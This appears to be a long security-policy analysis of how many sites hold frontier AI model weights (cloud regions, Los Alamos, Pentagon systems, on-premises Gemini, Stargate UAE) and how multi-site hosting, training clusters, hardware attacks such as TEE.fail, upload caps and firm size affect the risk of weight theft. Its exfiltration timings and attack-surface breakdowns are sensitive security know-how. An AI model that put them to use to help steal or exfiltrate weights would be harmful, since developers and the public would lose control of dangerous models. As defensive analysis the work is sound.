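The best-documented arrangement is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models. AWS runs the machines, and Anthropic's staff have no access to them, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*. Customers can use Claude from 27 AWS regions, which are groups of data centres in places such as Cape Town, Tel Aviv and the UAE. Some of these regions may not hold Claude's weights, because AWS can pass requests from one region to another. But in seven of them (three in the United States, plus Ireland, Stockholm, Tokyo and Melbourne), customers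 can have requests processed in that region alone, so each of the seven must hold the weights of at least one Claude model. The number of regions with weights is therefore between seven and 27.

Anthropic treated its riskiest model, Mythos Preview, differently, offering it on Bedrock by invitation only and from a single region in Virginia. A developer can sell widely and still keep its most dangerous weights in few places, at least for a while. Anthropic later opened Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 to every Bedrock customer, according to its *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

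Selling a model through a cloud provider doesn't always mean that another company hosts it. Anthropic sells one version of Claude through AWS that it operates itself, while AWS handles the billing. When Microsoft added Claude to its Foundry service in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's documentation at the time. OpenAI's models in Foundry, however, run on Microsoft's machines. Google also sells Claude, presumably from its own data centres.

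### OpenAI's widening circle

OpenAI used to share its weights with fewer organizations. In October 2023 it said that it did not distribute proprietary and unreleased weights outside itself and Microsoft, and that others used its most capable models through an interface. It was describing its practice at the time, not promising to continue it.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards took the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. This account comes from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes it at length. By late August the laboratory was running o3 on a classified network, using the Venado supercomputer, which it shares with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory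 (2025).

AWS now also offers the latest GPT models through Bedrock, according to its *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*. Every Bedrock model runs on AWS's own software, according to *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. OpenAI therefore depends on the security of AWS as well as that of Microsoft, whose failure to retire an old signing key helped hackers get into government mailboxes in 2023.

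OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for the Pentagon's classified work, in which OpenAI runs the safety software and some of its engineers hold security clearances. OpenAI refused to put its models on edge devices (equipment in the field) because the military might use them for autonomous weapons. The refusal also keeps the weights off equipment that an enemy could capture.

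In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and prototypes built under them became the basis for AI tools on its classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on how it could use Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other developers' models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called relying on one model a mistake. A customer that wants several models exposes several developers, and each time it drops a model, someone has to make sure that no copy of that model is left behind.

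### Gemini in a customer's building

Google has gone furthest in putting model weights on customers' premises. According to Google Cloud, it sells Gemini on equipment that can run without an outside connection, in sizes from one server to hundreds of racks. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government agencies and KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, among the early customers. In the connected version, Google still manages the hardware.

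Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, sells a version of Gemini on hardware that Google doesn't own. It runs on a Dell server with eight Nvidia chips, which customers can keep in their own buildings, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, expected major banks and research institutions to buy it, and other developers to follow with similar products. In 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supported this kind of installation for its latest models, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, though OpenAI made an exception for Los Alamos.

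### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. It is the first phase of a larger campus led by G42, an AI firm that the UAE's national security adviser controls, according to the Reuters story *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026.

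Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects the site to have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. If those models run in Abu Dhabi, their weights will be there too. The partners could instead use the site only for older or smaller models.

### How many places in late 2026?

No public count covers all the sites of any leading model. The table gives the known hosts.

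| Models | Known hosts besides the developer | What is known about the number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | AWS and probably Google's cloud; also Pentagon systems, which were dropping it in September | 7 to 27 AWS regions |
| OpenAI's closed models | Microsoft, AWS, Los Alamos and the Pentagon's classified cloud | At least three separate hosts, with the UAE to come |
| Gemini | Customers and resellers such as Cirrascale | Five named early customers, no total |

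OpenAI's total is "at least three" because Microsoft or AWS might also run the Pentagon's cloud. Gemini may well be installed in the most places, since an installation needs only one server, but Google also has the strongest reasons to build machines that their owners can't get into.

### The risk from several sites

Let q_i be the chance that someone steals the weights from site i in a given year. As with insiders, if the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

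1 − ∏(1 − q_i),

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the sites together. Eight sites at 1% each give 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. If one of the eight is at 5% instead, the total is 1 − 0.99^7 × 0.95, or 11.5%.

The weak site then accounts for over 40% of the risk, and spending money on the others won't make up for it.

| Change to the eight sites | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (seven at 1%, one at 5%) | 11.5% |
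| Halve the risk at the seven better sites | 8.3% |
| Cut the risk at the seven better sites by 90% | 5.7% |
| Bring the weak site down to 1% | 7.7% |

Bringing one weak site up to the standard of the other seven reduces the total risk more than halving the risk at all seven. The total can't fall below 5% while the weak site stays as it is, however well the developer guards the others. A developer with eight hosts therefore needs the right to inspect every host and to remove its weights from any that fails.

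Assuming independence overstates the risk for sites that share an operator. AWS runs the same software in all its regions, so one flaw may expose all of them. If half of each site's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all eight share, the yearly chance of theft falls to about 4.4%, because a thief who can already take one copy gains nothing from the other seven. A developer already in AWS's Tokyo region therefore probably takes on less risk by adding Melbourne than by adding a new company. The risks from local staff and physical break-ins still vary by site.

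The formula also treats every copy as equally valuable. A copy of o3 at Los Alamos was worth a great deal in May 2025 and much less by late 2026, when OpenAI had far stronger models. Copies on isolated networks tend to be old, because somebody has to deliver each update.

### Encryption in use

Confidential computing, which hides the weights in a machine's memory even from its administrators, could make an untrusted host safer. It depends on attestation, a way for a machine to prove what software it is running. The developer first sends the weights encrypted, without the key. When the machine starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's server releases the key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the one it expects. If an administrator adds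 code to copy the weights, the fingerprint changes and the server doesn't send the key.

Google uses protected virtual machines and Intel's attestation for Gemini on customers' premises, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. This should defeat a dishonest technician, a stolen disk and a host that secretly swaps the software. Driggers told VentureBeat that Cirrascale's machine holds the weights only in memory that empties when the power goes off. He said that if someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. He also says that it runs the complete Gemini model. He sells the machine, so his account needs some caution, but if he is right, the technology has improved since 2025, when Brundage reported that it couldn't handle full-size models.

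AWS has built something similar into Mantle, the system that runs Bedrock's models. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the system leaves out the tools engineers normally use to log in remotely, accepts only signed software updates, and requires attestation from the services that handle weights. Most of the assurances there concern customers' data. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* also claims "industry-leading" protection for weights, but gives no details. Even if no AWS technician can reach the weights, Anthropic and OpenAI still have to trust AWS as a company, because it designs the system and controls the updates.

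Attestation proves that a machine is running the expected software, but that software may have a flaw that a thief can exploit. Attestation also doesn't stop a customer from training a rival model on the deployed model's answers.

Physical access is the most difficult problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing secrets from Intel's protected systems, which a thief could use to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one and request the key. The attack requires opening the server and attaching a device, which is hard in a guarded data centre but easier in a customer's back room. Cirrascale's tamper detection might stop it, though a capable state could buy several machines to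 practise on.

Even imperfect protection can make a large difference at a weak site. Suppose the worst of the eight sites has a 5% risk of theft, with dishonest staff accounting for four of those five percentage points, and confidential computing stops 90% of thefts by staff. The risk at that site falls to 1.4%, and the total risk across all eight sites falls from 11.5% to 8.1%.

### Are government sites safer?

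A government may guard its copy of a model better than the developer guards its own. Los Alamos has armed guards, staff with security clearances and a classified network that a hacker can't reach over the internet. If the yearly risk there is 0.1%, adding it to eight ordinary sites raises the total from 7.7% to only 7.8%. Counting sites without considering how secure each one is can therefore be misleading.

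Even a well-guarded extra copy of a model can't lower total exposure unless it lets the developer close a weaker site. The developer also can't monitor an isolated network for suspicious activity. And guards help less against insiders, as the four known wartime spies at Los Alamos showed.

In the UAE, the host state is itself a possible thief. It controls the building, so it has plenty of time to attempt physical attacks, and it can put pressure on local staff. But the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for advanced American technology, and it could lose that access if it were caught stealing. OpenAI, however, may become less free to complain as it depends more on Emirati money. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies, while regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round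 of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. I would be surprised if the risk in the UAE were as low as at a comparable American site, but there are no figures to settle it.

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Emirati officials expect to spread most of the planned campus across the country and may put parts of it underground. These changes would make the campus harder to destroy, but spreading it out could make model weights easier to steal. If each site holds its own copy of the weights and has an independent 1% yearly risk of theft, going from one site to five raises the yearly risk that at least one copy is stolen from 1% to 4.9%.

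### Small developers that sell their models

None of these arrangements depends directly on how many people a developer employs. A firm of 5,000 that serves every customer from its own machines may have fewer hosts than a firm of 60 with three customers who each require a private copy of its model. Cohere is far smaller than OpenAI, and installing its models on customers' own servers is a central part of its business. A small firm may also find it harder to refuse such a request, since one bank or ministry could provide much of its revenue. OpenAI can afford to turn down a customer, but it also receives requests from many more governments.

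Cloud platforms give small developers some of the benefits of size. Because all Bedrock models run on Mantle, a sixty-person laboratory that sells through AWS gets the same basic protection for its weights there as Anthropic does, without designing it. But the laboratory has less power than Anthropic to demand an inspection or better terms.

A developer with no products avoids these extra hosts, which could be a decisive advantage at the highest security level. The speaker in *Security* lists as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at SL5 at all. If it couldn't, any firm that needed SL5 would have to stop selling access to its best model. A closed laboratory would have no sales to lose, but it would need someone else to pay for its training runs, and it would still have to protect the weights wherever it trained them.

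## Does frontier training force a large attack surface on any team?

Even a team of twenty with no customers needs a data centre and chips made by others to train a frontier model, which exposes it to many outsiders. If those outsiders pose most of the risk, being small protects the team much less than its headcount suggests.

### A frontier training run in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of the biggest data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The largest by power in November was the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The New Carlisle site cost $39.3 billion and has computing power equivalent to about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according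 to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026).

Developers rarely say how much of a site one training run uses. According to Epoch AI, the largest run of known size produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 calculations for the largest models of 2026. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a real run might get 40% of that. The table assumes that a run lasts 100 days and that its chips cost as much and use as much power as New Carlisle's.

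| | Grok 4 | Largest 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| H100s or equivalent | 145,000 | 375,000 |
| Power | 180 megawatts | 475 megawatts |
| Share of the site's cost | $380 million | $1 billion |

The last row spreads the cost of the site over five years and leaves out electricity, salaries and experiments. The Grok 4 column roughly agrees with published estimates. The run that drew the most power so far used over 100 megawatts (Poleg, *Frontier training power draw*), and the most expensive cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Poleg, *The price of the frontier*).

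So one site is more than enough for one run. But Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown has said that the company may use all of New Carlisle to build a single system, according to *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that developers also need a lot of computing power to test training methods before the main run. A team of twenty would therefore probably need a cluster all year.

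### The people and equipment that come with the site

| Who or what | Rough number for a large site | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Hundreds to thousands | Hiding devices in the building |
| Technicians and guards | Dozens to a few hundred | Touching servers and disks |
| Cloud administrators | Unknown | Changing software and permissions remotely |
| Makers of chips and network equipment | Unknown | Shipping altered hardware |
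| Remote-control chips on servers | Tens of thousands | Controlling a server from below its operating system |
| Power and cooling controls | Unknown | Sabotage, or a way into other systems |

The first two figures come mostly from *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reports that about 700 union tradespeople will work on one $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle. Amazon expects its planned investment in Indiana to create more than 1,100 permanent skilled jobs and provide work for thousands of electricians, builders and fibre-optic technicians.

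Most builders leave before any weights arrive, but anything they hid in the building can stay. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle's power to nearly double by early 2028, so construction crews there will still be working next to running models.

The remote-control chip in each server is a small processor that lets administrators restart the server, change its settings and update its firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. At eight AI chips per server, a training run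 on 375,000 chips uses about 47,000 servers whose firmware needs checking.

Chips are even harder to secure. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, someone who alters a chip during manufacture could get past every other defence. The standard calls for developers to test a sample before accepting a delivery, but sampling mostly catches widespread problems. If ten chips in 375,000 were altered and the developer tested 1,000, it would have less than a 3% chance of testing any of the altered ones.

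A state could also attack the computers that control power and cooling, though these matter more for sabotage than for theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* adds that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the amount of data that AI clusters move, and that lost computing time complicates the decision to contain an attack. If a training run costs $1 billion and lasts 100 days, stopping it to investigate an alarm costs about $400,000 an hour.

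None of these numbers depends on how many researchers the tenant employs.

### Why the weights are in thousands of machines

A model with five trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. During training, the cluster also stores running averages and more precise copies of the parameters, which can bring the total to about 14 bytes per parameter, or 70 terabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of all this takes at least 875 of them, and more to leave memory for the calculations.

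To finish in 100 days, the developer trains many copies of the model at once on different data and keeps combining what they learn. If each copy uses 3,000 chips, a run on 375,000 chips has 125 complete copies in memory. A thief who stole one eight-chip server would get only about 0.3% of the weights, and would lose those when the power went off. But anyone who can run software across the cluster could collect all the weights.

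The saved copies are easier to steal. Hardware at this scale fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failure can halt a run that lasts for weeks. The developer therefore often saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, so that it can restart from there. Saving once an hour for 100 days produces 2,400 checkpoints. Even if the developer keeps only one a day, it has 100 complete sets of weights in storage, and the later ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Encrypting the checkpoints helps, as long as the people who run the storage don't also have the keys.

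Failures also bring people into the building. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 375,000 would have nearly 180 failures a day. Suppose one in six requires somebody to handle a machine, which makes 30 visits a day. Under the *SL5 Standard*, a technician without the highest internal clearance needs a constant escort, and two people with that clearance must always be present. If each visit takes an hour, escorting is full-time work for about twelve people, which would leave a team of twenty with eight people to do research.

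In practice the team would rely on cleared staff from the host, and so would have to trust people it hadn't chosen.

### How long the weights take to leave

A cap on outgoing data protects against many of these people at once. The time a thief needs is simply

time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the outgoing link.

A sensible thief would compress the weights first. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the five-trillion-parameter model from 10 terabytes to 2.5, with some loss of quality.

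| Outgoing limit | Full weights (10 TB) | Compressed weights (2.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a common data-centre link) | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 116 days | 29 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 32 years | 8 years |

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that an upload limit might hold even if attackers completely controlled the servers behind it. The limit would have to be in separate hardware that those servers can't reconfigure, which the *SL5 Standard* calls for.

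Headcount isn't in the formula. A larger staff could matter indirectly because it needs more results from the cluster, but people read slowly. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 25 bytes a second, so 20 people need 500 bytes a second and 5,000 people reading without a break need 125 kilobytes a second. Even at the higher rate, sending out the compressed weights would take 231 days. The link must be much faster if the same machines also serve customers, or if AI agents outside the protected area work with the model's output. The *SL5 Standard* suggests reducing this traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or by sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out.

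The cap works equally well for large and small teams, so it removes one advantage of being small. It doesn't stop a technician from carrying the data out on a disk, since a disk that holds 2.5 terabytes fits in a pocket. Once the network is slow enough, people in the building become the main security risk.

### A floor under the attack surface

A simple model puts these pieces together. Let A be a developer's attack surface, with each way in weighted by how much damage it allows and how easy it is to use. Then

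A = F + s + p,

where F is a floor set by the computing power, s is the part that grows with staff and p the part that grows with products. A team of twenty can make s and p tiny, but it can't do the same to F. Suppose staff and products add 1 point for the small team and 50 for a large developer, and both train at one similar site.

| Floor (F) | Small team | Large developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
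| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 11 | 60 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 51 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 201 | 250 | 1.2 |

With a high floor, the small team's fiftyfold advantage almost disappears. But the difference is still 49 points in every row, so if each point adds the same amount of risk, being small avoids as much risk at a high floor as at a low one.

A patient thief might look for the cheapest way in rather than try them all. Suppose stealing the weights would cost $5 million through the data centre, $1 million through the large developer's staff, and $20 million through the small team's staff. The cheapest theft would then cost $1 million from the large developer and $5 million from the small team. Vetting the small team's staff more carefully would be wasted effort, because the thief already prefers the data centre. The large developer could match the small team by making its staff and software as hard to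 exploit as the data centre.

Nobody has measured the floor, F. The reported incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic started with phishing, misconfigured software, contractors and suppliers' products, and none started with a chip or a data-centre technician. This is some evidence that s and p matter more at present, but it is weak because none of those attackers is known to have got the weights. F probably matters most for the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. The *SL5 Standard* describes about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they could afford to tamper with hardware.

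### Whose machines developers rent

Safe Superintelligence comes closest to the imaginary team of twenty. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and in early 2025 it had about 20 employees and no product. It trains on Google's own AI chips, which Google agreed in 2025 to rent to it, so even this small developer depends on the computers of one of the world's largest computing companies.

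Large developers rent too, usually from several hosts. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and its cluster for Anthropic spans three states and had a million Amazon chips running Claude by October 2025, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic also rents from Google and pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites. It has committed roughly $800 billion in total to computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

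In the simple model, each additional site that holds the newest weights adds another floor. If F is 50 and the large developer uses four such sites, it has 250 points against the small team's 51, and the ratio goes back up from 2 to almost 5. A large developer can avoid much of this by keeping its best model at one site and using the others for experiments and older models, but it would then have to use some very expensive chips for less valuable work.

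### The host's strangers and the host's guards

A tenant can't choose the host's technicians and may not know how many there are. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the worst case is a host whose executives order the theft. A team from the host would have unlimited physical access and could alter the access logs. Anthropic trains its models on the machines of Amazon, Google and SpaceX, competitors that develop AI models of their own. A host caught stealing from a tenant would probably lose its other tenants as well, which is a strong deterrent only if the theft can be detected.

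Confidential computing would reduce the need to trust the host, but current AI chips only partly support it. According to the *SL5 Standard*, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor. New chip features take years to design, and a team of twenty has little influence over what Nvidia or Google builds.

Tenants who rent only part of a site also risk exposing data to other tenants. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears a chip's memory properly, the next tenant may be able to read what the last one left there. A developer that rents whole buildings avoids this. A run on 375,000 chips would need whole buildings anyway, but a small team's early experiments might not.

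However, the host has guards, hardware specialists and a security team that no group of twenty could hire. Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes how much an AI project has to defend, including an operating system whose core alone has over 20 million lines of code. A reader who had worked at two of the biggest technology companies replied that both wrote their own firmware for most of their hardware and maintained their own fixes for public software. He advised small firms to rent from Google, and thought that this and a few related precautions would give them 80% to 90% of the practical protection Google's own staff have. This is one person's rough guess, and it applies more to everyday attackers than to top state operations. Still, a small team that built its own data centre would have just as many strangers on site at first, and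 no experience managing them.

A better argument for the small team is that it can simplify its site. It needs only one location, one kind of chip and one set of training software, so it can remove everything else. The speaker in *Security* thinks that reaching SL5 will require radically reducing complexity, and says that frontier engineers won't move to the desert to work beside their data centres. Persuading twenty people to move is at least imaginable, and if they did, the site would need no connection to a distant office.

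RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a sealed site with one-way data links, fixed software, few features and tight limits on who can enter. RAND says developers could build it now with proven technology, but designed it for running finished models. Researchers who train a model change their code constantly, and under the *SL5 Standard* they couldn't write code interactively on the protected machines. They would have to test and sign each change first. This would slow a small team as much as a large one, and perhaps more, because a larger share of its people would be waiting.

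### Cheaper training and distant sites

The computing power needed to train a given model gets cheaper quickly. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by late 2025, according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. A team content with a model like GPT-4 could rent a small part of such a site, but it wouldn't be a frontier developer. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year, while the computing power of the largest single site doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which means it slightly more than triples in a year. If both trends continue, a frontier run will take up a larger share of the largest site each year.

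That could push developers towards training one model across several sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s. New Carlisle should have about 1.7 million in early 2028, but Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin may be big enough on its own. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* expects the largest 2028 models to take 2 × 10^28 calculations. On Lee's figures, the Wisconsin site could do that many in a little over four months if one developer had all of it.

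Training across distant sites would make a cap on outgoing data less effective, because the sites have to exchange model updates, and a full update is about as large as the weights. A link that can carry one update a minute can therefore carry the stolen weights in about a minute. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained small models while exchanging updates 500 times less often, but a link just fast enough for that would still let a thief copy the weights in about eight hours, or two if the weights were compressed. The *SL5 Standard* bars direct network connections between protected areas at different sites and requires large transfers to travel on encrypted disks. It mentions a daily exchange by disk as one speculative way to train, but says that training across sites may turn out to be impossible under these rules. A small team couldn't avoid this problem either, and a second site would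 also add a building full of people it doesn't know.

A much more efficient training method would help the small team most. If the team found one that needed a hundredth of the computing power, the frontier run would fit on about 3,750 chips in some 470 servers and draw about 5 megawatts. Twenty people with enough money could own the building that housed them, hire its few technicians themselves and inspect every machine. But a rival would then want to steal the method even more than the weights, and the method would be harder to confine than the weights are.

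## Do larger organisations suffer more breaches?

Larger organisations are more likely to report a breach in a given year, but they report far fewer breaches per employee, and a typical breach costs them a smaller share of their revenue. These figures come from ordinary businesses, because there are too few frontier developers for meaningful statistics. Most of the attackers were criminals looking for money, so the figures are only a rough guide to the theft of model weights.

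### Breaches per organisation

The UK government surveys a random sample of firms, so its data include breaches that never became public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It counts any breach or attack that a business had noticed in the previous 12 months. This definition is broad, and only 19% of the affected businesses reported a harmful outcome. The survey also counts cyber crimes, a narrower category.

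| Employees | Businesses in the sample | Any breach or attack | Cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 1,154 | 42% | 17% |
| 10–49 | 507 | 46% | 24% |
| 50–249 | 296 | 65% | 41% |
| 250 or more | 155 | 69% | 48% |

The chance of a breach rises with size, but most of the increase comes before a firm reaches 250 employees. A sixty-person AI laboratory would be in the third row and OpenAI in the fourth. Those rows contain so few firms that the difference between them has a margin of error of at least nine percentage points, which is larger than the measured differences of four points for breaches and seven for crimes. The survey therefore doesn't show that firms with 250 or more employees are more at risk than firms with 50 to 249.

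A firm's sector may matter as much as its size. In information and communication, 63% of firms reported a breach or attack, compared with 43% of all businesses. Most firms in that sector are presumably small, yet the sector's rate is close to that of firms with 50 to 249 employees.

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) finds a much steeper rise. Cyentia, a US research firm, used a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a firm's information. It grouped firms by revenue and compared the number of incidents in each group with the number of firms. On this measure, firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million scored 2.1 in 2024, while firms with $10 billion to $100 billion scored 77, about 37 times as high. Anthropic belongs in the second group, since it has about 5,300 employees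 and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee, or roughly $35 billion in total.

Cyentia also estimated each firm's chance of having at least one incident in a year. Firms with revenue above $100 billion are only about six times as likely to have one as firms with revenue below $10 million. This measure counts a firm once, however many incidents it has that year. It also leaves out every firm that has never appeared in the database, which probably makes small firms look more at risk than they are.

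The gap in incident rates between large and small firms is narrowing. Since 2008 the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms with revenue below $100 million. For those above $100 billion it has fallen by a third or by half (Cyentia gives both figures). Cyentia speculates that large firms' security budgets may have kept up with their growing attack surfaces while small firms' budgets have not.

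An earlier Cyentia study, summarised in Claims Journal (2020), put the yearly chance of a breach at about 50% for the 250 largest US firms and 2% for small and medium ones. That 2% is far below the 42% of tiny British firms that told interviewers about a breach or attack. The countries and years differ, but most of the gap is probably because the Cyentia study counted public breaches, while the British figure includes any breach or attack a firm noticed.

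A 2021 paper by Kamiya and colleagues in the *Journal of Financial Economics* also found that successful attacks were more likely at US listed companies that were larger, better known and richer in intangible assets. AI developers of all sizes have many intangible assets.

Large organisations seem to suffer more breaches than small ones, relative to how many of each there are. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 22,625 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, and defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. Where the organisation's size is known, 7,153 breaches were at organisations with up to 1,000 employees and 466, or 6%, were at larger ones. In the UK, only 0.6% of employers are businesses with 250 or more employees, and even fewer have more than 1,000. If the British mix of firms is typical, large organisations' share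 of breaches was more than ten times their share of firms.

That comparison is crude, because Verizon doesn't know the size of the victim in the other 15,006 cases, or two thirds of the total. It also has no count of the firms that weren't breached. According to an appendix, the report's percentages shouldn't be treated as probabilities. Ransomware played a part in 48% of the breaches, for example, but that doesn't mean any given firm has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

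### Breaches per employee

The UK shares can be converted into yearly rates and then divided by headcount. Suppose breaches strike a firm independently, at an average of λ a year. The chance of at least one in a year is then 1 − e^(−λ), so

λ = −ln(1 − share).

For businesses with 250 or more employees, the share is 69%, which gives −ln(0.31), or 1.17 breaches a year. The Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025) reports 8,335 such businesses employing 11.2 million people, an average of 1,349 each. The rate is therefore 0.87 breaches a year per 1,000 employees. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following rates.

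| Employees | Average headcount | Breaches per firm | Breaches per 1,000 employees | Crimes per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 3.6 | 0.54 | 151 | 52 |
| 10–49 | 20 | 0.62 | 31 | 14 |
| 50–249 | 97 | 1.05 | 11 | 5.4 |
| 250 or more | 1,349 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

From the top row to the bottom, headcount rises about 370-fold, while the rate per firm roughly doubles and the rate per employee falls by a factor of more than 170. On average, a firm with twice as many employees has only about 9% more breaches, or 16% more cyber crimes. But in the basic formula for insiders, doubling the number of people with access roughly doubles the risk, as long as the risk is small.

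The assumption of independence is wrong, though. Businesses that suffered any cyber crime reported a mean of 19 in the year and a median of three. If crimes struck independently, the average victim would have had about 1.1. A few firms are evidently hit repeatedly, and a question about whether a firm had any breach doesn't measure that. Large firms would each need about 200 breaches a year to match the smallest firms' rate per employee, and a company that counted every phishing email could easily reach that number.

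Cyentia's comparison of incidents with firms avoids this problem because it counts repeated incidents. Between the two groups of firms compared above, revenue rises about a thousandfold and incidents per firm rise 37-fold, so incidents per dollar of revenue fall by a factor of about 27. This drop is much smaller than the one in the UK table.

Neither calculation shows an economy of scale in the strict sense, because neither accounts for how much firms spent on preventing breaches. A large firm might have fewer breaches per employee because it spends far more on security. For a developer worried about theft of its weights, the chance of a breach per organisation matters more than the rate per employee, since a single theft would expose the weights however many people work there.

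### Losses as a share of revenue

Large firms lose more money than small firms in a typical breach, but less relative to their size. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed 69,683 US cyber insurance claims, 38,181 of which had led to payments, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025.

| Firm's revenue | Median loss | Threshold for the worst 2.5% of losses, as a share of revenue |
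|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million | $38,000 | Over 7% |
| $25 million to $250 million | $96,000 | 2% or less |
| Over $250 million | $283,000 | 2% or less |

Cyentia's figures are higher because they come from public records, which tend to miss minor incidents. Its median loss is $357,000 for firms with revenue below $100 million and $2.2 million for firms with revenue above $10 billion. The smaller loss would be 0.7% of annual revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue, while the larger would be 0.004% for a firm with $50 billion, a share about 160 times smaller.

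The largest losses show the same contrast. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24% of claims from companies with at least $2 billion in revenue came to $5 million or more, compared with 0.7% of claims from smaller companies. But $5 million is 0.04% of the average large company's revenue in that study and nearly 5% of the average smaller company's.

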